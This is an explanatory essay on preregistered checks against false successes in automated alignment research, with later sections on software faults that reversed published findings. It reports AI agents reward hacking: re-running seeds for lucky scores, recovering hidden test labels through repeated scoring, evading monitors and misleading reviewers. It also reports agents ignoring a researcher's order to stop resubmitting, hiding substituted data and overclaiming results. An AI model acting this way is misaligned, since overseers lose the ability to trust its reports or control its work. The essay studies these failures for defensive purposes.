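# Preregistered Failure-Mode Checks for Automated Alignment Research

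## Automated alignment researchers and the checks proposed for them

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend and to find out where they don't. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says on its *Alignment* page that its team works to understand the risks of AI models and keep future ones "helpful, honest, and harmless". Much of this work is experimental. A researcher picks a fault, such as sycophancy (a model's tendency to give in to a user's mistaken belief), changes a model's training, and measures whether the fault becomes rarer.

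AI agents, meaning language models that can search the web, write code and run it, now carry out such experiments with little human help. An agent that proposes, runs and reports alignment experiments this way is called an automated alignment researcher. These agents work quickly and cheaply, but some of the successes they report are false. One proposed remedy is the preregistered failure-mode check. Before an experiment, the agent records a specific way a positive result could mislead, a test that would expose it, and the outcome that would make the agent withdraw or weaken its claim. The errors a check must catch depend on how the agents work and what they claim to have found. Two studies that Anthropic published in 2026 describe both in detail.

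### One cycle of an agent's work

In the later of the two studies, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built a harness, which is the software around an agent that supplies its tools, instructions, memory, limits and scoring. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, work in it on the same fault at the same time.

Before the five agents start, four others survey the literature and write an entry for each method they find, with a recipe for reproducing it. Each agent then begins a cycle by reading the survey, a briefing, and a leaderboard of what the team has tried so far. The briefing defines the fault and names the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that will decide the score, but shows none of the questions. The agent then searches the web again, ranks a few candidate methods, and writes up its first choice as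 a short paper without results.

One of these papers dealt with sycophancy. The agent proposed to ask a small model a question, challenge its answer with a stock reply such as "Are you sure?", and have the model write two continuations, one that keeps the answer and one that gives way. Training would then make the first continuation more probable relative to the second. The agent expected the model to hold firm on questions outside the training data too.

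The agent then writes the code. A separate model, called a monitor, checks the program against the rules, which forbid training on benchmark data or on answers from a stronger model. If the monitor approves, the program trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. An evaluator that the agent cannot access then runs the tests and returns the scores. The agent posts its result and code to a forum that the other four can read, and a new session begins with a memory file that carries over what the agent has learned. The cycle repeats for up to 48 hours or until the scores stop rising. Repeatedly adjusting a method to raise a fixed score is called hill-climbing. The agents proposed 1,601 methods across all their runs.

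### April 2026: weak-to-strong supervision

The earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a single problem and more freedom. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, including the mistaken ones. This setup represents a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. In the main task, the student had to judge which of two chat replies was better.

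The agents tried to raise a quantity called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 75% after learning from the teacher has a PGR of 0.75, and one that only matches the teacher has a PGR of 0.

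Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days. Their work took 800 agent-hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The 0.97 may overstate the method's performance, because agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues concede that this turned their test set into a validation set, which is used to choose between methods, and the chosen method tends to look better on such data than it is. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plain-language account of the study, gives more informative results from other data. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still about double the human baseline for coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse.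 When the researchers moved one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and the company's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that their simple scoring approach was partly responsible. The agents had clearly found something that worked on one dataset with one pair of models, but the results of the further tests were not strong enough to support a broader claim.

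Anthropic also chose the problem because it suited automation unusually well: a single number measures success. Most alignment problems offer nothing so convenient.

### August 2026: ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues studied a wider range of problems, but only ones that existing tests can measure. Their agents worked on ten failures in small open models with two to seven billion parameters. The failures included sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help), hallucination and concealing uncertainty.

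For each failure, the agents hill-climbed three to five benchmarks. The score on each was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the new method closed. The harness combined these scores by their geometric mean, so a method that left even one benchmark at or below its starting point scored zero overall. A further gate rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. Because of the sample sizes, this gate caught only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following fell in all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

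The researchers then ran held-out tests, which they had kept from the agents. Each failure had one hidden benchmark that tested for it with different material. For sycophancy, this was a dataset of multi-turn conversations built on false presuppositions. The researchers also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. Finally, they repeated the training on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

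Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Sycophancy was among the hard cases, and the best method closed 26.4% of the gap. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the methods picked for the Petri audits beat it in almost every comparison. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version.

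A run by Chen and colleagues shows how much the held-out tests matter. They let a team optimize against only one benchmark for prompt injection, the failure in which a model obeys instructions planted in the data it processes. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the team had not optimized against, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that training made the model worse. An agent that reported only the first number would have given an accurate score but been wrong to claim success on prompt injection. Even with several benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean a better result under Petri, where the winner on deception did no better than a method from the middle of the leaderboard.

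The comparison with human researchers, which drew attention, is weaker than it first looks. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year in technical AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea and covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. But the agents' whole advantage was that they could see a score and try again, which the humans could not, so Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which pushes it upwards. On deception, Anthropic compares the 85% of the gap closed by the agents with 20% for the humans, but the 20% is an average over the human proposals. The agents' method performed 20% better than the best human proposal.

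Chen and colleagues first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. By November 2026 they had dropped "reliably" from the title and added "well-characterized". The new title fits the evidence better, since researchers already knew how to measure every failure in the study.

### A small invented case

Suppose an agent is trying to make a small language model less sycophantic. It tries 20 training variants and scores each on the same 200 test prompts, in which a user states a false belief. The untrained model goes along with the user on 40% of the prompts, and the model trained with the best variant does so on 33%. The agent reports that this variant reduces sycophancy.

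The claim rests on 14 prompts out of 200. It may be true, but if none of the 20 variants had any effect and their scores varied independently around 40%, the lowest score would still be about 33.5% on average, because a score on 200 prompts has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

If luck does explain the drop, the agent has produced a spurious success, meaning a positive result whose stated explanation is false. Honest error can also produce one. For example, the scoring program might count an empty reply as a refusal to agree with the user, so that a variant that often produces empty replies ranks first. Another cause is reward hacking, which means raising a score by means that defeat its purpose, such as slipping the test prompts into the training data. Agents in both Anthropic studies did some reward hacking. Deliberate sabotage, in which an agent corrupts research to serve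 its own aims, is a different problem because such an agent could also choose checks that it expects to pass.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could fail badly without any sabotage. They worry that agents could produce compelling output with critical, systematic errors that nobody spots, leaving developers confident that a system is aligned when it is not. The volume of output makes this more likely. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, Arcadia Impact's alignment team describes runs of about 16 hours in which four to six Claude agents submit a couple of hundred findings. The team struggles to judge how good a run has been, partly because the agents' descriptions of their work drift into language the researchers cannot follow.

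### The three parts of a check

A failure-mode check has three parts. The first is a specific failure, such as "The winning variant scored well by luck, because it was the best of 20." "The result may not generalise" would be too vague to test. The second is a test for that failure. In this example, the agent runs the winner and the untrained model on 1,000 new prompts that were not used to choose the winner. The third is an outcome that would count against the claim. The agent might commit to withdrawing the claim unless the winner's rate of sycophancy on the new prompts is at least four points below the untrained model's. The check is preregistered if the agent records all three parts in a dated form that it cannot alter before it sees the new results.

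The third part is the easiest to leave out. One of the human proposals in Chen and colleagues' comparison, a method against deception, came close to a full check. Its author saw that a model trained only to resist pressure might learn to contradict users by reflex, and therefore added cases in which the user's premise was true. The model was supposed to "stay low" in how often it wrongly "corrected" those premises. The author thus named a failure and a test but gave no number for "low", so almost any result could pass. The agents' own papers, which the harness froze before training, had no section for ways a gain might be false.

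Fuller versions of these checks exist outside alignment research. Agents designed experiments, wrote code and drafted analyses for *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), a study of automated decision-making in a game and a conveyor simulator. The research team fixed the plan for every experiment in advance. It also tested every analysis script on positive controls, where a known effect should appear, and negative controls, where none should, before using it on the real results. The safeguards caught two errors, one of them a statistic that wrongly included decisions taken without ammunition. These catches show that the safeguards could detect errors, but not how many they missed.

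Checks of this kind might also hinder the agents. During development, Wen and colleagues found that agents did worse under a fixed sequence of steps than when they organised their own work, because the sequence pushed them into full experiments before they had tried the idea in a small test. The team did not confirm this at full scale, but it is a reason not to require a plan for every attempt. The sycophancy agent could try its 20 variants in any order as exploratory runs, choose the best one, and then write its checks before the confirmatory run on new prompts.

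## False successes recorded in automated research

A failure-mode check can expose only failures that someone named in advance, and it is hard to guess how an agent will go wrong. Wen and colleagues predicted none of the ways their agents cheated. When they patched the environment, the agents found new ways to cheat.

Researchers have documented false successes in several automated systems by reading logs, setting traps and asking experts to grade the results. Some agents cheated, while others made honest mistakes or overinterpreted their data. The difference matters when designing checks, because a careless agent will run a test that could disprove its claim, but a cheating agent may look for a way around it.

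### Picking the luckiest run

Two models trained by the same method differ slightly because some details, such as the order of the training examples, are random. A number called the random seed fixes these details. In the most extreme case Wen and colleagues describe, an agent trained models from many seeds, kept the one with the best test score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. The test score could then no longer show whether the chosen models were really better.

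Limiting the number of submissions did little to prevent the cheating, which stopped only at limits of around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and kept cheating.

Chen and colleagues classed seed picking as cheating and searched for it after each run. A monitor split the full record of an agent's work, including its written reasoning, into chunks and scored each for suspicion from 1 to 5. Any chunk that scored 4 or more flagged the method, and Claude Opus 4.8 then read the whole record to confirm the finding. The team counted 39 cheating attempts among the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent re-ran the same model in the hope that noise would raise its score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent copied the format of a benchmark into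 its training data while trying to evade the monitor, and in eight it tried to mislead the model that reviewed proposals. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one attempt, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a method the team reported.

The true rate may be higher than 2.4%. The monitor relied partly on agents writing down what they intended, and Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The count also leaves out luck that agents didn't seek, such as the upward bias in the best of many honestly obtained scores. The same check deals with both sought and unsought luck. In the invented example, the sycophancy agent needs to test its winner on new prompts whether it tried 20 different variants or re-ran one variant 20 times.

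A researcher who watches only the score can miss this behaviour. Arcadia Impact's alignment team published three case studies in August 2026. In the first, agents had to teach a model bundles of invented concepts without making it less coherent. The score climbed steadily, and the researcher in charge reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. The team then ran "check-ins", in which it branched off an agent's conversation partway through the run and asked the agent what it was working towards. Another model judged how well the answer and the agent's behaviour matched the researcher's intention. One agent had stopped its own run to copy a competitor. Another had decided that the hidden test was mostly noise and had submitted more than ten near-identical configurations in a row to exploit that noise. None of this spoiled the run as a whole, but the researcher had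 not noticed it. The team acknowledges that check-ins have an obvious weakness, since the agent can lie.

Arcadia's third case study went worse. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers had adopted Claude's opinions, and a language model graded their submissions. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents had worked out that the grader's scores were noisy and resubmitted the same text until it got a high score. A repeat with a different model went much the same way. The researcher dismissed the repeat entirely, which was also a misjudgement, because the check-ins showed that it included stretches of real research.

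Selection can also distort results when no agent decides to cheat. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that turn a task description into a finished paper. They looked for four pitfalls: choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data into training, choosing flattering metrics, and selecting results by their test scores. They invented a problem so that neither system would have seen it before. In it, a program must learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes.

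Both systems have a component that compares finished experiments and picks the one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues gave this component sets of five experiments in which the same one was best on the training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. A component that ignored test scores would have kept its choice. Agent Laboratory picked that experiment in 78.5% of trials before the reversal and 43.5% after it, and The AI Scientist v2 did so in 82% before and 31.5% after. The AI Scientist v2 also picked the experiment with the worst training and validation results in 49% of trials after the reversal, compared with none before.

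The harness was at fault because its developers had given the component access to test scores, so each system could inflate its results by following its normal procedure. Luo and colleagues' experiment clearly shows that test scores influenced the choice, but it doesn't measure how much this inflates the results in a typical paper, because real test scores seldom contradict the other results so completely.

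They found less evidence of deliberate selection. When Agent Laboratory had to choose four benchmarks from a list of 20, it took the first four in 82.4% of cases, whatever the order of the list. The AI Scientist v2 did favour easy benchmarks. The easiest of five tiers made up 18.0% of its choices when it was given only the benchmarks' names, and 47.1% when it was also given the best previous score on each. Neither system appeared to choose between two metrics according to which made its results look better, but Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which metric the instructions mentioned first. The AI Scientist v2 often ignored both and reported something else.

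### Leaked test data

Wen and colleagues removed all the test labels from their agents' machines, but the agents recovered some of them through the scoring service. In a task with only two possible labels, an agent can change its prediction for one example, leave the others as they are, and submit again. The score rises if the new prediction is correct and falls if the old one was. The agents did this for the five examples they were least certain about. With unlimited submissions and exact scores, an agent could use the same method to recover the labels of 1,000 examples in 1,001 submissions.

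This was plain cheating, and it happened even though the labels were out of reach. An agent that can request its score repeatedly can use those scores to learn about the test. One of Arcadia's agents did this more openly. It declared the public test uninformative and began to optimise against the hidden test, whose score it saw after every submission.

Luo and colleagues tested whether their two systems peeked at test data by secretly flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that it had learned from the test labels. They ran each system 20 times and found no peeking.

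The AI Scientist v2 twice reported an impossible score: 100% accuracy on data in which a fifth of the labels were wrong. Luo and colleagues examined the runs and found that the system had not used the data they supplied. In five of its 20 runs, it had tested its method on a subset or on data it had made up. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs, and the reason recorded in its logs for using synthetic data was faster training or prototyping. Its two papers did not mention the substitution, and those by The AI Scientist v2 sometimes omitted it too.

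The logs show no sign of an intention to deceive, but a reader of the papers would have believed a false result. The trap worked because Luo and colleagues knew the highest score that an honest run could reach. They designed it to detect one fault, and it also exposed another. It would have missed a system that made up its own data and scored 65%.

### Shortcuts that pass a second test

Holding back a test set does not help if the same shortcut works on it. Wen and colleagues' mathematics task required the student model to judge whether a proposed answer to a problem was right. The agents found that the most frequent answer to each problem was often correct, so a method could score well by counting answers. In the coding task, the agents grouped the proposed programs by the language model that had probably written them and worked out which groups contained more correct programs. The researchers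 had used several models to prevent the style of any one of them from revealing the answer.

Neither shortcut has much to do with weak-to-strong supervision. Yet methods that used such shortcuts scored well on out-of-distribution tests, which use different material from the training data. The mathematics tests came from a different competition, and the coding tests used harder problems from the same collection. Wen and colleagues do not explain in detail why the shortcuts survived. A likely reason is that the test questions were new, but the team had produced the candidate answers in much the same way as for the training data. Wen and colleagues recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets, and they used only the chat task for hill-climbing because it was harder to hack.

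A check on the invented sycophancy result could fail for the same reason. A model that contradicts every user would score perfectly on the original 200 prompts, and also on 1,000 new ones unless the agent added prompts in which the user is right, as the human proposal against deception did.

Some shortcuts are not clearly cheating. On the coding task, some agents wrote tests for the proposed programs, ran them, and used the outcomes as labels. Wen and colleagues count this as reward hacking. It bypassed both the weak teacher and the strong student, so the score was no evidence about how the student learns from the teacher. Testing is still a sensible way to find out whether a program works, and a software company would want its agents to do it.

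Even a method that breaks no rules can depend on peculiarities of the data the agent used to develop it. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is common among their agents' ideas, based partly on the production trial, where the half-point improvement was within noise. They reported that result as a failure to transfer. An agent that reported it as a gain would have claimed more than the data supported.

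### How scores and teammates encourage cheating

The same model may cheat in one setting and not in another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), by Sumer Vaid, describes preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. In the first, agents received programming problems with one faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. An agent that wrote code to pass the faulty test broke its instructions, so Vaid could identify cheating from the code alone.

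When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 or 16, where agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round. They could not have been copying one another, because the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence, given only to the teams, saying that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance. When single agents received the same sentence with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated.

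Seeing teammates cheat made agents more likely to cheat. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and marking the cheat as rejected did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These were short programming tasks with a planted fault, and the rates may be quite different in alignment research. But the agents in both Anthropic studies shared their findings and code, so if one of them had found a way to exploit the score, the others could have learned it quickly.

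Arcadia's agents also responded strongly to their scores. During the work on the blog post, the researcher told them to stop resubmitting and do good science, but they prioritised their original instruction to maximise the score. In the repeat, one agent restarted with an empty memory and began to collect and analyse posts from the Alignment Forum. After it lost first place on the leaderboard, it immediately went back to trying to raise its score.

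In Arcadia's view, the second case study was the run that went best. The agents had to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) in a model and make it survive later training without harming the model's general abilities. They reached the top of the scale almost immediately, so the score was no longer useful. They then devised harder tests of their own, used them to improve their methods, and eventually found a way to make the backdoor survive random fine-tuning. A repeat with one fewer agent produced roughly the same behaviour.

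Arcadia's team concludes that the agents were free to pursue the purpose of the task because they could no longer raise their score. That is plausible, but the team did not run the same task with a score that kept rising, and planting backdoors may suit agents better than writing an argumentative blog post. The result still shows that agents can invent stricter tests of their own work without being told to. It is less certain that they would do so while they could still raise their score.

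### Correct results with false explanations

An honest agent with a sound score can still be wrong about why its method works. Eulig (2026), in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this in particle physics, where he could compare each explanation with the data. He gave Claude Opus 4.6 a simulation of a light detector buried in ice and asked whether photon arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons.

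Muons and electrons can be told apart by when their light arrives. A muon travels in a straight line and emits light at a fixed angle, so a sharp cluster of photons arrives first. An electron sets off a compact shower whose light arrives over a longer period. A good measure is therefore the share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first one. At 10 metres, this share was 37% for muons and 17% for electrons.

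Eulig ran five agents without any hint about what to measure. Three of them calculated the share of photons that arrived in the first 20–25% of each event's own time span. At 10 metres, this share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, which separated the particles well, but at 25 metres the difference vanished. The agents attributed the difference at 10 metres to electrons producing a sharper burst of early light, but the opposite is true. Electron events contain far more photons, and a few very late ones stretch the time span, so most of the others fall into its first quarter. The agents could have discovered their mistake by counting the photons in the first nanosecond, using data they already had, but none did.

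Eulig found that the agent reached a correct result but gave an explanation that its own data contradicted, or made a claim more general than its tests supported, in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with two other models. The abstract on ICML's website gives 4 of 8 for the other models, probably because the paper classes one of those runs as an ordinary failure, since its result did not hold up either. These proportions are only a rough guide because there were few runs and the categories require judgement.

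One of the four Opus runs is especially relevant to preregistered checks. Eulig had given five agents background information that included a false claim about the early light, and all five tested the claim and rejected it. The agent in this run then chose the overall spread of arrival times as its preferred measure. Despite having tested the claim it was given, it carelessly defended this choice by asserting that the geometry of a muon's path produces a spread of 10–15 nanoseconds, when its own table gave 6.73.

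Another five agents had to follow a fixed procedure that included asking what could be wrong with their conclusions. None of them gave a false explanation of the kind Eulig was looking for. This is encouraging, but the procedure also required them to test at 25 metres, where the misleading measure breaks down, so the improvement may have come from the extra data. The procedure also did not make the agents good at physics, since three of the five fell back on counting photons and so offered no explanation that could be wrong.

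*EurekaBench* (2026) tests whether agents can discover scientific mechanisms, and its results are similar. The agents were very good at making their predictions more accurate, but on many problems the mechanisms they proposed violated basic common sense. The agents often relied on untested assumptions and stopped before resolving what was uncertain.

An explanation can also become false when an agent changes the method but keeps the name. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take a machine-learning project from idea to paper with language models doing nearly all the work. One project was supposed to combine a learned simulation of an environment with a search through possible plans. Training was so slow that the program completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour. The coding agent replaced the search with a simpler standard technique and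 continued under the original title. Any success would then have been credited to a search the program no longer performed.

A second agent, which evaluated the experiment, called the name a misnomer. It also noticed that both the new method and the baseline had avoided every hazard in the test environment, so the experiment could not have distinguished them. The coding agent had run into a practical obstacle and chosen the easiest workaround. Trehan and Chopra saw the same tendency in other projects and call it implementation drift.

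### Reports that claim too much

An agent can also introduce errors at the last stage, when it writes up its results. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents claimed more than this in their write-ups, and the article is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Epoch could recognise the exaggeration because it already knew what a good result looked like, but in most research nobody has a known result to compare against.

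Agents can also read too much into a failure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the model had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing time. One or more of each paper's original authors then graded the model's submission, and they rejected both.

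One agent had to design a detector for changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. It tried six statistics based on the model's internal workings, found that none of them helped, and concluded that the internal workings offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent had shown only that those six statistics did not work. Although the result was negative, the agent presented it as a discovery, and other researchers might abandon a promising approach because of it.

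Kirgis and colleagues read the raw records and all the code, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented anything. The agents tended to begin with attractive claims and give them up when the evidence went against them. In the other project, a comparison with a rival method on an equal training budget overturned the paper's headline claim. When a replication appeared to reverse one paper's negative conclusion, the agent checked its own statistics and found an error.

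The agents' response to criticism was more troubling. Each agent could send its draft to a separate reviewer agent, and the reviewer of the detector paper raised the same objection as Nguyen, that failure with six statistics proves little. The objection was right, but nothing obliged the agents to act on it. The two agents went through about fifteen rounds of review without receiving a recommendation to accept. They responded to serious objections by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and continued with the same approach. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools.

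The graders assessed only two papers, knew that an agent had written them, and had their own views on how to answer the question. However, another run with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems, and the reviewer agents had independently raised many of the graders' objections.

Trehan and Chopra found that their agents repeatedly declared success despite obvious failures. They trace this to how work passed between agents. The agents that evaluated the experiments relied on summaries written during the work instead of the raw logs, so an optimistic summary could hide a broken experiment. The agent that wrote up the work tended to describe it as the first of its kind.

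Only one of their four projects produced a finished paper. It reported that a proposed way of detecting jailbreaks did not work, and it was accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a conference for research led by AI systems. Even on this project, people had to step in because the agents had not flagged faulty outputs and statistically insignificant results, and their first draft played down the study's limitations.

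Another project failed because of ordinary programming errors. The agents set out to train a simulated environment to preserve the meaning of images instead of their exact pixels, and to compare it with an established system called Dreamer. The coding agent rebuilt Dreamer but passed it a reward of zero at every step, so the component meant to learn from rewards had nothing to learn from. A separate line of code prevented the new training objective from affecting the model. The rebuilt baseline performed 95% below published benchmarks, yet the agents still tested their hypothesis against it. The evaluating agent eventually judged the comparison invalid.

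At the start of this project, the agent that proposed the idea listed potential pitfalls: a loss of physical accuracy, biases inherited from the image model, high computing costs and unstable training. These were reasonable concerns about the idea, but none would have led anyone to check whether the rewards were all zero.

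## Software faults that changed published findings

The zero rewards in Trehan and Chopra's project showed up in the baseline's very poor results, but many software faults produce no visible sign. The program finishes without a warning and returns a reasonable-looking number, which the researchers publish. Such faults have reversed the findings of careful scientists. Their papers and retraction notices usually give enough detail to identify which test would have exposed the fault, and often that test would have taken only minutes.

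### Reversed signs and swapped groups

Between 2001 and 2005, Geoffrey Chang's laboratory published structures of two proteins, MsbA and EmrE, that carry substances across bacterial membranes. The structures were wrong. *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* (Jeffrey, 2009) traces the mistake to one step in a program the laboratory had written.

Crystallographers work out a protein's structure by firing X-rays at a crystal and measuring the scattered beams. The beams come in pairs, labelled (h, k, l) and (−h, −k, −l). If the crystal contains heavy atoms, the two beams in a pair differ slightly in strength:

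Δ = |F(h, k, l)| − |F(−h, −k, −l)|

F is the amplitude that the program calculates from a beam's measured intensity. Chang's program swapped the two amplitudes, which reversed the sign of every difference Δ without changing its size.

The analysis has to choose between two mirror-image arrangements of the heavy atoms, and the wrong arrangement is consistent with the wrong sign. Together, the two errors produced a readable map of the protein's mirror image, whereas the wrong sign alone would have produced an unreadable map.

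Jeffrey reproduced this with data from two other proteins. He reversed the signs, ran standard software, and found that the usual quality statistics were almost the same for the correct and reversed data. In a very detailed map, the error would be hard to miss, because only mirror-image amino acids would fit. The first MsbA study had a resolution of 4.5 ångströms, at which even the direction of a helix's twist is very hard to see.

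MsbA's high free R factor was still a warning sign. The free R factor measures how badly a model predicts measurements that crystallographers held back when fitting it. Chang's group attributed the high value to disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 copies of the model at once, which lowered it by seven points. They also discarded weak measurements, and they chose which measurements to hold back at random, even though the crystal's symmetry made these resemble the ones they had fitted. Jeffrey thinks they cared more about getting the free R factor into the "publishable range" than about looking carefully at how the model fitted the data. This is much like an agent hill-climbing on a test that is supposed to be held out.

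Part of MsbA resembles a protein whose structure was already known, but comparing the two would not have helped the group catch the error. When Jeffrey made the comparison, the correct structure matched the known protein better than the wrong one did for MsbA from one species of bacterium, but slightly worse for MsbA from another. He suspects that the comparison was biased because the researchers knew about the resemblance before they built their models.

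A much better test would have been to run the program on data from a protein with a known structure and compare the signs with those from a standard program. Chang had seen no need for this. He told Gawrylewski, a reporter for *The Scientist*, that he had considered the software's output as trustworthy as a social security number. Other laboratories' work on related structures exposed the error in 2006, five years after the first paper. Chang, Roth and colleagues (2006) withdrew their *Science* papers that December in *Retraction*, and further notices brought the number of withdrawn papers to five.

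A reversed label also led a clinical trial to report the opposite of its true result. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University randomly assigned 240 hospital patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to usual care or to a three-month support programme run by specially trained nurses. In 2018, they reported in *JAMA* that patients in the programme had averaged 0.72 hospital admissions and emergency visits for the disease over six months, compared with 1.40 under usual care. In fact, patients in the programme had averaged 1.40 and those under usual care 0.72.

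Aboumatar and Wise (2019), in *Notice of Retraction due to a programming error*, explain that the analyst accidentally reversed the two groups when changing their codes from 1 and 2 in the original file to 0 and 1. The analyst wrote some test programs, but their output showed only a variable called "arm", without the names of the groups, so it looked the same whichever group was which.

The corrected difference has a p-value of 0.004, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, but a p-value cannot show that the groups are mislabelled. Checking whether the result was plausible would not have helped either, because the researchers had designed the programme to keep people out of hospital and a benefit was unsurprising. The harm also seemed explicable once it came to light. AJMC's *Journal Retracts, Republishes COPD Study After Authors Find Intervention Created Harm* (2019)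 reports that an editorial suggested frequent contact with nurses had made patients anxious and led them to seek unnecessary care.

The fault went uncorrected for about ten months after publication, and Aboumatar and Wise do not explain how the team noticed it. By then the false result had reached practising doctors through NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises medical research and later corrected its summary.

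The simplest test would have been a two-by-two table of patients' original and new codes. Checking even a few patients against the randomisation list would have been enough to catch the error. Johns Hopkins now compares the group assignments with the trial team's list at the start and end of every analysis, and a second analyst reviews the match.

When the team redid the whole analysis, they found more errors. For example, someone had given the worst possible quality-of-life score to participants who died after the six-month study period. The original paper reported a significant improvement in quality of life, but the corrected data showed no significant difference. Catching one fault is therefore a good reason to look for others, so the sycophancy agent shouldn't just fix a swapped label and report the new number.

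### Faults outside the analysis

Some faults corrupt the data before analysis begins. Julia Strand, a psychologist at Carleton College, studied how much mental effort people use to understand speech in noise. In 2018, she and two colleagues reported that people responded faster when they could see a circle that grew as the speech got louder. All 96 participants showed the effect.

Strand explains in *When Science Needs Self-Correcting* that the effect came from a timing error. In the control condition, she had programmed the clock to start before the speech was presented. This added time to every response made without the circle, so the circle seemed to make people faster. The corrected paper reports that the circle slowed them down. Retraction Watch's *I was shocked. I felt physically ill* (2020) reproduces the journal's notice, which attributes the original result to an error in the "stimulus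 presentation program".

Strand's team had taken many of the precautions that reformers of science recommend, including preregistering their analyses and sharing their materials, data and code. The preregistration specified how they would analyse the response times but didn't ensure that those times were correct. They had also replicated the effect at another university, but with the same flawed program.

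The same thing could happen to the sycophancy agent if its winning variant scored well because of empty replies. A second test on 1,000 new prompts would rule out luck, but the same scoring fault would produce another excellent score.

Strand discovered the fault in October 2019, after a follow-up study failed to find the effect. Every participant had shown the effect before and now none did, which she knew chance could not explain. A simple test before the study could have replaced the participant with a device that pressed the key a fixed time after the speech began. The recorded times should have been the same with and without the circle. Feeding dummy data into the analysis program would not have exposed the fault, because that program worked correctly.

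The computer can also affect a result. Chemists often identify a molecule by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which measures how its atoms respond to a magnetic field. They calculate the measurements that each candidate structure should produce and see which fits best. In 2014, Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye published a protocol for doing this, with scripts to automate part of the calculation.

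The scripts combined numbers from two types of file. According to ChemistryViews, they relied on the operating system to list both types in the same order, so that each file would be paired with the right partner. On systems that listed them in different orders, the scripts combined numbers from mismatched files without any error message.

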